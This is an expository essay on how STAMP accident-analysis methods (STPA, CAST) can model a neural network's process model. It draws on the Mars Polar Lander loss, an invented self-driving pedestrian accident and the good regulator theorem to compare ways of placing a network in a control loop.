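# Modeling a neural network's process model in STAMP accident analysis

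## The process model in STAMP, and why a neural network complicates it

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen in engineered systems. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) contrasts it with the older view of an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. In STAMP, a loss results from inadequate control, meaning that the person, program or organization responsible for keeping the system's behavior within safe limits did not do so. A part may have broken, but a loss can also occur when every part works as its designers specified.

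Two methods are based on STAMP. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident, and investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to work out why an accident happened. The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and find the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

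Both methods depend on the process model, which is a controller's understanding of the process it controls. According to Leveson, a mismatch between that model and the real process usually explains accidents in which components work properly but interact badly. The concept developed around human operators and hand-written software. An investigator can interview an operator or read hand-written code, but can do neither directly with a trained neural network.

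### The control loop

In a basic control loop, a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and uses feedback about that process to choose its next action. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, switching the heater on or off is its control action, the air in the room is the controlled process, and the temperature reading is the feedback. Real systems stack such loops. On an airliner, the flight crew controls a brake control unit, which controls the wheel brakes.

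A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by stating the opposite of each hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft maintain that separation.

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which they hold to be a complete set, and illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brakes:

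- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The brakes stay off during the landing roll.
- The controller gives an action that is unsafe in the context. The brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
- The controller gives a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- The controller stops a continuous action too soon or keeps it up too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

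The same brake command is right on landing and dangerous on takeoff, so the description of an unsafe action must include its context. Leveson and Thomas add that the context must state the actual condition of the process, not the condition the controller has registered. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" follows this rule, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" breaks it by including a cause in the description of the event. A process-model flaw can explain an unsafe action only if the analyst has first described the action without mentioning the flaw.

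### What a process model contains

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions for controlling a process. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it, the last of which has a counterpart in a theorem of cybernetics that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. The model may be tiny. A thermostat needs the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes, whereas air traffic control needs a large number of variables. Whatever its size, and whether it sits in code or in an operator's head, Leveson gives it the same contents:

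- the current state of the process, as values of the system's variables;
- the ways in which the process can change state;
- the required relationships among the variables.

An analyst breaks the current state into process-model variables, quantities whose values determine whether a control action is safe. Leveson and Thomas derive these variables from the controller's responsibilities. An automatic brake unit has to brake on landing, so it needs a variable for whether the aircraft has landed, and feedback for that variable, for example from switches that register weight on the wheels. The values the controller holds at a given moment make up its state estimate, which feedback keeps current. Leveson and Thomas call these values the controller's "internal beliefs", a phrase that is problematic for machines.

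The control algorithm, as distinct from the process model, is the rule by which the controller chooses an action, given that model and its inputs. In one passage Leveson counts "control laws" among the contents of the model, but her classification of accident causes lists the algorithm and the model as separate parts of the controller, each with its own flaws. Suppose that a room is at 15 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and the heater stays off. If the thermostat's process model holds a value of 25 degrees, the rule is sound and the model is wrong. If the model holds 15, the rule is at fault. The two faults need different repairs.

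A process model may not match reality because it was wrong from the start, feedback is missing or false, the controller updates it incorrectly from good feedback, or a time lag leaves it temporarily out of date. Leveson considers the most common flaw to be incompleteness, where the model defines no appropriate behavior for some state or disturbance that then occurs. Even a sound controller has to infer true values from measurements.

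### A conventional case: the Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as planned, when the spacecraft turned for its descent to Mars, but never regained it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) named premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board could not exclude other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told the House Science Committee that nobody could know whether the lander had got as far as firing its engines, but that if it had, premature shutdown was almost certain. The account below therefore describes the probable accident, though the flaw in the software is certain.

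The board's assessment of the flight software, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, describes the touchdown logic. Each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two consecutive "on" readings set the variable Indicator State to TRUE for that leg. A TRUE value for one leg was enough to stop the engines, because the lander could tip over if they kept running for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown.

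At an altitude of about 1,500 meters the legs swung out from their stowed position, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two consecutive "on" readings, a pulse of under 10 milliseconds never did, and for those in between it depended on when the samples fell. Most of the leg tests produced pulses long enough to matter. After the pulse the sensor went back to reading correctly, but no line of code set Indicator State back to FALSE. About a minute later, at 40 meters, the radar reading opened the gate that allowed engine shutdown. The software then ran a health check on the sensors and marked them good, since they were now correctly giving no touchdown signal. The shutdown rule consulted three variables:

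| Variable in the software | What it stood for | Value at 40 meters | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator State | this leg has touched down | TRUE | leg in the air |
| Indicator Health | this leg's sensor works | GOOD | sensor working |
| Event Enabled | the lander has come down to 40 meters | ENABLED | at 40 meters |

All three conditions held, so the software commanded shutdown. The lander was falling at about 13 meters per second and would have struck the surface at 20 meters per second or a little more.

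In STAMP's terms, the process-model variable is "on the surface: yes or no". The software had this set to yes when the true value was no. A feedback pulse a minute earlier had caused the error, and the logic had no step that used the correct readings that followed to fix it. The unsafe control action was of the "too early" type, because the software commanded engine shutdown while the lander was 40 meters above the surface. The shutdown rule was reasonable and would have kept the engines running if the value of Indicator State had been correct. For the lander planned for 2001, engineers added a line that resets the variable to FALSE.

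Leveson uses the case to show that an accident can happen although no component has failed. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. The legs deployed properly, the pulse was normal for such sensors, and the software, she writes, performed as its requirements specified. However, JPL found that the system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 meters (later 40) above the surface, and that engineers left this rule out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the system requirements. Leveson's example still holds if one judges the software as a component, against the specification its programmers worked from.

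A smaller discrepancy shows how much the analysis depends on its source documents. Leveson and Thomas write that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early, to even out the load on the processor. According to JPL, early sampling was a system requirement that grew out of processor trouble on previous missions. An investigator who relied on the handbook would put that decision one level too low in the control structure.

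### Where CAST asks about process models

In a CAST analysis, such a reconstruction is one part of a wider inquiry. Leveson's chapter on CAST presents the steps in the order below, and the lander case illustrates each one.

1. Set out the proximal events: leg deployment, false signal, 40-meter gate, shutdown, impact.
2. Define the system and the hazard. The hazard here is that the engines stop before the lander reaches the surface.
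3. Document the safety control structure. The flight software controls the engines. Above it stand the software and systems engineers at Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the prime contractor, and a small management team at JPL.
4. Analyze the physical process: the legs, sensors and engines, and how they affected one another.
5. Analyze the higher levels of the control structure, controller by controller. JPL found, for instance, that a leg test had given signs of the false signal two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, and that the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from the review.
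6. Examine coordination and communication. The mechanical engineers may not have passed on their test results to the software engineers in time.
7. Examine how the system changed and drifted toward higher risk. The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder, and Leveson notes that the accident reports criticized a poor transition from close oversight of contractors to mere "insight".
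8. Generate recommendations, such as repeating any important test that turns out to have been flawed.

As the analysis moves up from the physical process, it examines the process model of each controller. For a human controller, this means establishing what the person believed and which cues supported that belief. Leveson's example is the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. He ordered the ship to sail assuming that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light there showed their position. His process model had the wrong value for the variable "doors: open or closed", and he had no feedback to correct it.

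For software, the investigator asks which variables the program held, what values they had at the time, and which inputs had set them. The evidence is code, design documents and logs. JPL's board had no log from the lander, but it could work out from the code what value Indicator State must have had after a 20-millisecond pulse. Developers have process models too. The programmers' model of the sensors did not include a false signal at leg deployment, so the program's model did not include one either.

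### What changes when the controller is a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A small one takes a list of input numbers *x*, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and computes

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), then *y* = *Vh* + *c*

Here *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* hold the weights, *f* is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and *y* is the output. The intermediate numbers in *h* are the activations. Large networks chain many such steps and may have billions of weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the ones its designers want. Engineers then usually freeze the weights, so they stay the same from one input to the next, while each new input produces new activations. Some networks also carry activations forward from one moment to the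 next, which gives them a form of memory.

Two uses of neural networks in control need separate names. A perception network turns sensor data into descriptions, such as the class and position of an object in a camera image, and another controller, often ordinary code, acts on them. A policy network turns observations directly into control actions.

Suppose a trained policy network had replaced the lander's touchdown logic. It receives recent readings from the three leg sensors, the radar altitude and the rate of descent, and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the engines stop. After the crash, an investigator recovers the inputs and weights, reruns the network and gets 0.93. The investigator can repeat the calculation exactly and inspect every number in it, but can't take the usual step of finding the variable for "on the surface" in the specification and comparing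 its value with the truth. The network's design documents give the number and size of its layers, its input and output formats, the training data and the training objective. They don't define a variable like Indicator State, because no engineer wrote one. The activations may track contact with the ground, perhaps through hundreds of numbers that are also used in other calculations. It is equally possible that they don't, and that the output depends on some combination of sensor pulse and altitude that corresponds to no variable an engineer would name.

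A policy network also lacks the boundary between process model and control algorithm that the lander's code had. In that code, Indicator State was part of the model and the shutdown rule was part of the algorithm, so the board could fault the variable without faulting the rule. A policy network computes its action in one continuous chain of arithmetic. An investigator may count the early layers as the model and the late ones as the algorithm, but nothing in the design marks where one ends and the other begins.

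A perception network is easier to investigate. If the network returned only a label, "touchdown: 0.93", and ordinary code combined the label with the altitude and issued the command, the investigator could compare a named variable's value with the truth and read the control rule that used it. The investigator still couldn't read the step from sensor readings to label. In the real case, JPL found the missing line of code in that step.

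STAMP already covers numbers in a data file. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar satellite and its Titan/Centaur launcher through a typing error in a load tape, a file of values for the attitude control software, and she treats the tape's contents as essentially part of that software's process model. Weights are also stored values on which the controller's behavior depends. But unlike a value on the tape, a single weight has no correct version that an engineer could look up. Training sets all the weights jointly, and a second training run from a different random start would ordinarily produce different weights with much the same behavior.

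Incompleteness is also harder to find in a neural network. A reader of conventional code can look for a state that no branch handles, as the engineers eventually did with the lander's uncleared flag. A network has no missing branches to find, because its arithmetic produces an output for any input of the right format. That includes inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the outputs for those have the same form as any others.

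Finally, the investigator loses the standard used to judge that the lander's software had not failed. Leveson points out that failure exists only relative to requirements, whether written or assumed. Engineers commonly state a network's requirements as a rate, such as classifying 99 percent of a test set correctly. A network that meets this requirement may still be wrong in one case out of a hundred, so the requirement does not settle whether the wrong output on the day of the accident was a component failure.

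## Deciding where the network sits in the control loop

An investigator has to place a neural network in the control structure before asking about its process model, and STAMP doesn't specify where. Software can be a sensor, a controller or equipment that a person operates, and the same network may fit more than one of these roles. The choice determines where the investigator records a wrong output, and therefore which questions to ask next.

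Analysts have four main options: they can treat the network as part of the feedback path, as the part of a controller that maintains its process model, as a controller in its own right, or as part of a process that people control. An invented accident lets us compare them.

A car drives itself along a city street at 50 km/h at dusk while a driver supervises. Ten times a second a perception network, the detector, turns a camera image into a list of objects. A hand-written program, the tracker, adds an object to the car's map of its surroundings once the detector has listed it in two consecutive images. Another hand-written program, the planner, brakes if the map shows a person in the car's path. A pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road 40 meters ahead. The car could stop in about 14 meters, and it reaches the pedestrian in just under three seconds. In that time the detector processes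 29 images and lists the pedestrian in three of them, never twice in a row. Neither the planner nor the driver brakes, and the car hits the pedestrian.

### The network as part of the feedback path

Here the analyst treats the detector as a sensor, like the camera that feeds it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise treats computer vision as a way of sensing the environment, though one with high error rates. In the typical autonomous vehicle it describes, eight vision components send their outputs to modules that merge the data and locate the vehicle on a map, and a planning subsystem then chooses the trajectory.

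A wrong output is now inadequate feedback. Crombie and Byrne (2023) include the term in a list of 21 ways an STPA control loop can go wrong, in their Aerospace Corporation slides, *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. In the pedestrian case, the car's controller received inadequate feedback for 26 of the 29 images.

An analyst who places the error there will ask how often the detector is wrong, whether a second source such as radar could have contradicted it, and whether the planner allowed for error. The last question is a good one. The National Academies recommend that a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 meters ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. The invented car had no such rule, and its object list had no entry for an unidentified object.

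A sensor such as a thermometer drifts or breaks for physical reasons, whereas a network's errors depend on what is in the picture and what was in the training data. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on snow in the background. If an engineer responds to the pedestrian accident by adding a second camera that feeds the same detector, the detector may well miss the pedestrian in both images.

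Automotive standards make a similar division. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, concentrates on systematic and random failures of hardware and software and does not address the performance limits of AI components. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a failure, and it pairs a "functional insufficiency" with a "triggering condition". In an example from *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025), a car perceives lanes insufficiently, snow covers a curb stone, and the car drives over the curb toward people at a bus stop. For the invented car, the insufficiency would be poor detection of people in dark clothing and the trigger would be dusk. With this pairing, the analyst has to name the condition in the scene. But "insufficient perception"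 could refer to the camera, the network or the tracker, so the pairing doesn't identify where the error belongs in the control loop.

### The network as the part that maintains the process model

The analyst can also draw the controller's boundary just behind the camera. The images then count as feedback, and they were good, since a person could have picked out the pedestrian in them. The car's software updated its process model wrongly, so its variable "person in path" was no when the true value was yes. Crombie and Byrne list this error as a process model that ignores feedback or interprets it incorrectly.

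The Mars Polar Lander investigators drew the boundary in the same place and found the flaw in the code that stored the touchdown readings. If they had classified that code as part of the sensors, they might have recommended better sensors instead of adding the missing reset line.

With the boundary here, the analyst asks which variable was wrong, what set it and what should have corrected it. Those questions lead to the tracker, which discarded three correct sightings because it required two in a row. Its designers presumably had a reason for this rule, such as keeping the car from braking for reflections. An analyst who took the detector for a faulty sensor could easily stop before reaching the tracker.

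Drawing the detector and tracker inside one controller has two drawbacks. It hides the interface between them, although different teams or companies may have built each one. It also suggests that the network stores something, but this detector starts afresh with every image. The value that persists is in the map, which the tracker writes.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) study software systems that change their own configuration while running. Such a system has components that monitor, analyze, plan and execute, all working from a common store of knowledge. Diemert and Weber treat the store as a shared process model and each of the four components as a controller. Under this scheme, the car's map would be the process model and the tracker would be a controller that writes to it. The drawback is that every program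 with write access becomes a controller, which stretches the term considerably.

### The network as a controller

A policy network fits this placement best. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems built with machine learning:

- a linear regression model, a simple weighted sum, that warns Dutch clinicians of sepsis in preterm infants;
- a Canadian project in which a program trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, sets the insulin doses of people with diabetes;
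- text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The lead author carried out the analyses using published work, meetings with developers and, for the image generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The analyses produced nine control diagrams, three for each system. In the insulin case, the trained program is a controller. Its control action is the suggested dose, its process model is a "map of the environment", and its control algorithm is a "reward model".

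The last label is doubtful because a reward in reinforcement learning normally shapes the program during training. Unless the program also uses a reward model to plan ahead while running, the reward has no part in choosing Tuesday's dose. An investigator who looked for the control algorithm in the reward would be examining what the developers trained the program toward, which may differ from the rule it learned.

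When the network is a controller, a wrong output is an unsafe control action. The analyst asks which safety constraint the network was responsible for, what feedback it received, and whether anything stood between its command and the machinery. Zimmermann's master's thesis from Stuttgart outlines one such safeguard, a monitor that converts unsafe control actions from neural networks into safe ones and is built from the elements of an STPA analysis.

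The detector in the pedestrian case fits the role of controller badly. The analyst would have to treat its object list as instructions to the planner, so that the unsafe control action becomes "the detector does not provide the entry 'pedestrian' when a person is in the path". The standard questions about a controller would then reveal little, because the detector cannot register whether the planner acted on the list, receives the next image either way, and has no choice of actions. This reading would also make the planner the controlled process, even though the planner failed to command the brakes.

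### The network as part of the process that people control

The remaining option moves the analysis up a level, so that people control the car and the network is one of the things inside it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use this arrangement in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to classify how people lose control of systems that contain AI. They acknowledge that an AI can be controller or controlled process, and sketch several arrangements, but develop only the one with a human controller and the AI inside the controlled process. They leave out automated AI controllers and AI that assists a human controller.

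The process model is therefore the human controller's model of the AI. Barrett and colleagues list things the controller may misjudge, including the AI's goals, capabilities, and past behavior, changes made by updates, and distribution shift. Two of their six scenarios for a flawed process model fit the pedestrian case. In one, the controller overestimates the AI and relies on it for something it can't do, as the driver may have done at dusk. In the other, the controller assumes that operating conditions still match the training data, and monitoring doesn't reveal that they have changed. This second scenario treats distribution shift, usually described as a problem with the network, as something people failed to take into account.

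Barrett and colleagues tried the scheme on one hypothetical system, an AI agent that monitors chats for bomb threats on behalf of an intelligence agency. They report that it was straightforward to apply. They did not compare it with other methods or claim that it finds every hazard.

The people in the loop need not be operators. Crombie and Byrne analyzed a system that uses two language models to read managers' weekly reports and flag possible risks. In one of its 13 control structures, the controller is the model's developer, the control action is tuning criteria, and the feedback is training results. The process model is the model's false-positive rate so far, and it would be flawed if the developer had the wrong rate. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts training, human oversight, government regulation and software that validates the model's output among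 the controllers of a machine-learning system. One of its examples of an unsafe control action is output validation that suppresses correct answers. The tracker suppressed three correct detections in this way.

For the invented accident, the main finding would be that the driver does not brake while a person is in the path and the car is not braking. A careful analyst will also ask what led the driver to rely on the car and who approved the detector for use at dusk. Even then, the network is just equipment that behaved unexpectedly, and the analyst has little reason to look inside it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that methods for examining an AI's inner workings suit development better than operation. That is sensible advice for someone supervising a running system, but an investigator has time to use these methods after an accident.

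### Comparing the findings

The table sets out what would go on record in each case, including the three images in which the detector was right.

| Network drawn as | Record of the missed pedestrian | Record of the three correct detections | Repair that suggests itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the feedback path | Inadequate feedback to the car's controller | Feedback that the process model ignored | Add radar; have the planner allow for errors |
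| Part that maintains the process model | "Person in path" has the value no, true value yes | Discarded by an update rule that is too strict | Retrain the detector; change the tracking rule |
| Controller | Entry "pedestrian" not provided | Control actions that the planner did not carry out | Set a safety constraint for the detector; add a monitor |
| Part of the process that people control | Unexpected behavior of the car | Output check that suppresses correct answers, if the analyst draws the tracker as a controller | Restrict use at dusk; alert the driver |

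All of these entries are accurate, and a thorough analyst could reach every repair from any starting point. But analysts have limited time, so the box they start from affects which repairs they find. The three correct detections are the clearest example. Acting on them only requires changing a rule in ordinary code, but an analyst can easily overlook them without examining the step between the network's output and the map.

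The analyst describes the car's own unsafe control action the same way wherever the network sits in the control loop: the planner does not command braking while a person is in the path.

### Training stages and single layers as control loops

Most published analyses model the system in operation but not its development. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with terms for machine learning and autonomous systems. From 144 papers they selected 31, published between 2015 and 2023, most often about autonomous road vehicles. All 31 model the system in operation, and only two also model its development. None represents anything smaller than a whole component.

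Qi and colleagues see both as gaps. A network's error may come from its data, training or design, and an analyst cannot discover these causes by watching the network run. They propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the network's layers and for the stages of its development, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. In the development loops, the developers are the controllers.

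Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake run by a deep Q-network. This kind of network takes in a description of the situation and returns a number for each available action, an estimate of the future reward from taking it. The software then picks the action with the highest number. Qi and colleagues number five of the unsafe control actions they find:

- UCA-1: incomplete design of the reward function.
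- UCA-2: wrong setting of hyperparameters, the values that developers fix before training.
- UCA-3: the braking component does not provide the correct action signal.
- UCA-4: the kernel size or stride of a convolutional layer is too large, so the layer extracts too little information.
- UCA-5: there is a gap between the estimated highest number and the true one.

UCA-1 and UCA-2 are valid unsafe control actions because a developer issues them, they can lead to a hazard, and another developer could have acted differently. But Qi and colleagues go too far in claiming that the original STPA cannot identify such actions. Leveson's method lets the analyst put developers in the control structure, and in the lander case the software engineers were above the flight software. The survey supports the narrower claim that analysts of learning systems have rarely included developers.

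UCA-4 fails the same test. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values they cover, sums the products, and passes the result on. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. While the car is driving, such a layer does not meet STAMP's requirements for a controller, because it has no safety constraint to enforce and gets no feedback from the layers after it. Its output is an intermediate number in a calculation, and the layer does not choose it from among alternatives.

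The kernel size and stride are also the same in every image, including those in which the car brakes correctly. Whether a control action is unsafe depends on context, but these values don't vary with context. They are hyperparameters that a developer chose before training, so UCA-4 is a case of UCA-2 assigned to the wrong controller. UCA-5 is also a cause. A poor estimate of reward may explain why the component sent the wrong signal, and Qi and colleagues say that UCA-3 can be broken down into such layer-level problems. Their four remedies for UCA-5 support this reading, because all of them, such as varying the training data and adding extra reward signals, are things for developers to do during training.

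Training forms a feedback loop in which errors lead to changes in the weights, but the training program is the controller in that loop, and it controls the layers. An analyst may still find evidence about a wrong output by examining the network layer by layer, without treating the layers as controllers.

The comparison between DeepSTPA and ordinary STPA is weak evidence for either method. Qi and colleagues used other researchers' earlier STPA of an emergency brake as their baseline and rated the two methods on six attributes. For identifying hazards and causes, they rated STPA "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". These are the inventors' own ratings, with no independent analysts, no count of the hazards each method found, and no accident to check the results against. They expected DeepSTPA to find more beforehand because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe control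 actions. That is true even when the added control actions don't belong in the diagram. They also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more complex.

### A rule for choosing

For a network in a system already in operation, the analyst can decide where the network sits in the control loop by following each output to whatever receives it.

1. Does the output tell something else what to do? If the receiver has to comply, the network is a controller. The insulin program and the braking network belong here, even if they also carry information from one moment to the next.
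2. If not, does the network keep values that later decisions use? Then it belongs with the process model. An example is a network that follows objects from image to image and remembers a pedestrian who has gone behind a van.
3. If it does neither, it only reports, and it belongs in the feedback path. Crombie and Byrne describe such a network, which looks for faint targets in infrared images and processes each image without reference to earlier ones.

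By this rule, the detector in the invented car is part of the feedback path, the tracker and its map belong to the process model, and the planner holds the control algorithm. The analyst should still draw the detector as a separate box behind the camera. Otherwise the analysis would record a good image and a bad object list together as "bad feedback" and omit the question of what the network learned in training. A network with several outputs, such as an object list and a proposed steering angle, may need several entries.

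Treating the network as something people control is compatible with the other three placements, because it describes a higher-level loop, in which the driver supervises the car and the engineers train and release the detector. An accident analysis needs both this loop and the one below it, and the network appears in each.

The first question can be hard to answer from the design alone, as Rismani and colleagues show with the sepsis alert. The alert is feedback if clinicians may disregard it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because it then constrains their decisions. A thermometer remains a sensor even though the thermostat always reacts to it, because the rule for reacting is the thermostat's own. The sepsis alert differs because the hospital's order removes the clinician's authority to decide. Such an order can change without any change to the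 model's weights, so the analyst needs the operating rules in force on the day of the accident as well as the design documents.

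## Deciding what to call the network's process model

Once an analyst has drawn a network as a controller, or as the part of a controller that keeps its process model up to date, STAMP calls for an entry under "process model". For the Mars Polar Lander, the entry was a named variable. For a network, the analyst could enter any of six things or leave it blank, and the choice determines which errors count as process-model flaws.

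To compare the options, suppose that two cars hit the same pedestrian. One is the invented car from the last section, which has a detector, tracker, map and planner. The other has a single policy network that takes in the camera image ten times a second and returns a steering angle and a brake command.

### Seven possible answers

The easiest choice to defend is a record that ordinary code keeps outside the network. In the first car this is the map, which the tracker writes and the planner reads. Diemert and Weber would choose it because they treat a shared store of knowledge as a process model. Any investigator with a log of the map would also choose it, because the log records named variables and their values at the time of the crash. The analyst would have to reject this choice if the braking decision bypassed the map, for example because an emergency function took its input straight from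 the detector. The second car has no such record, so this choice only fits systems in which the network is one of several modules.

A perception network's output belongs in the process model only if later code uses it unaltered. In the first car, the detector's output was right in three images while the map was wrong, and only the map affected the brakes. An investigator who has no log of the map and uses the detector's outputs instead could therefore miss the flaw. A policy network's output is the control action. If the analyst called the brake command the process model, every unsafe action would be a process model flaw by definition, and the process model could no longer explain the action. Some policy networks also return a description of the scene, such as a list of objects to display on the dashboard. That description may be right when the command is wrong, because the network can compute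 the two along partly separate paths.

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks would look for the process model in the activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) cites mounting evidence that agents trained without an explicit model may learn an implicit one. For the second car, these researchers would claim that some pattern of activations differs according to whether a person is in the path, and that the brake command depends on this pattern. Investigators can test the first part of the claim with probes, which try to read a variable off the activations, and the second by altering the activations and rerunning the network. If either test fails, the claim is wrong for that variable. Every network has activations, but in a network without memory they last only as long as the calculation for one image.

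Leveson's process model includes the current state of the process, the ways the process can change, and the relationships among its variables. Frozen weights can hold all of these except the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that even action policies can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. An analyst might propose that the detector's weights rely on pedestrians standing out from their background, as most did in the training data. The proposal is wrong if the detector does equally well with dark coats on dark streets, all else in the images being equal. Any trained network may rely on such regularities, but finding out which ones requires tests like this.

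The designers' assumptions are often easier to document. Leveson gives the example of pacemakers, whose designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began using pacemakers in children, and the assumption no longer held. In the pedestrian accident, an investigator might find a specification stating that the detector works at dusk. That specification is good evidence of the designers' process model, which belongs to the development loop whatever the type of network. Because training fits the weights to the data and not to the specification, it is poor evidence of what the network learned, and test results from dusk scenes could contradict it.

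An analyst can also infer a model from behavior alone. The second car's network might brake for people under street lamps but not for people between them, as if it believed the unlit stretches were empty. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals. If the description fails to predict braking in new scenes, it is wrong. But several descriptions may pass the same tests, and an observer can describe almost anything in this way, whatever its architecture.

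The remaining option is to leave the entry blank and treat the whole network as a control algorithm. Diemert and Weber allow this by writing that a STAMP controller "may also have" a process model. According to Richens and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior needs no explicit representation of it. For a small policy network without memory, a blank may well be the most accurate entry. A blank is wrong if identical images lead to different commands depending on what came before, or if the analyst finds activations that pass both tests above. It also conflicts with STAMP's premise that every controller has a process model.

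### Does every controller need a process model?

Leveson argues that a controller needs a process model to be effective, though an automated controller's model may be embedded in its control logic. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she bases this requirement on a theorem. She also applies it to software that only advises people, reasoning that such software controls the process indirectly.

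The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator takes an action *R* while the rest of the system is in a state *S*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. The states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator's behavior consists of the probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

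*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. Therefore all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Varying them achieves nothing, and the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the state:

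*R* = *h*(*S*)

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, calling a regulator a "model" of a system means only that its actions are a function of the system's state. A thermostat that turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm is a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

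*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper greatly overstate what its proof shows. A regulator whose action depends only on the state behaves like one that first works out the state and then acts, but it need not do this internally. The proof also treats the regulator's action as a function of the true state, as if the regulator had perfect information. A regulator that merely copied the state to its output would therefore count as a model.

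The assumption of perfect information is the more serious problem for accident analysis, because a process-model flaw occurs when a controller holds a wrong value, and a controller with perfect information never would. Entropy is also an odd measure of safety. A car that hit every pedestrian would always produce the same outcome, so its entropy would be zero. Finally, the theorem is about optimal regulators, and a network's contribution to an accident is a reason to doubt that it is optimal.

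Wentworth repairs the theorem by replacing entropy with the average value of the outcomes, and the true state with an observation that may be incomplete. The simplest optimal regulator then chooses its action based on the probabilities of the possible states, given the observation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows the outcome to be partly random. These versions suit real controllers better, but they still describe only what an ideal controller's behavior is equivalent to, and don't establish what any particular controller contains.

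STAMP doesn't need the theorem, because an analyst can ask which process-model variable had the wrong value without assuming that every controller has such variables. That question nearly always has an answer for hand-written software, but it may not have one for a neural network.

### What a competent policy reveals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from a different starting point. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history of the process and returns an action. A goal is a chain of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several chains. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could achieve.

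From such an agent an engineer can recover the transition probabilities of the process, that is, the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose the engineer wants to know how often hard braking on a wet road leads to a skid. The engineer gives the agent a choice of two goals: brake hard a hundred times with at most ten skids, or brake hard a hundred times with more than ten. Each goal starts with a different first action, so the agent's first action reveals which goal it is pursuing. A competent agent will tend to pursue the likelier one. By repeating this with other numbers of skids, the engineer finds the point at which the choice flips, and from it an estimate *P̂* of the skid rate. The error is at most

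|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

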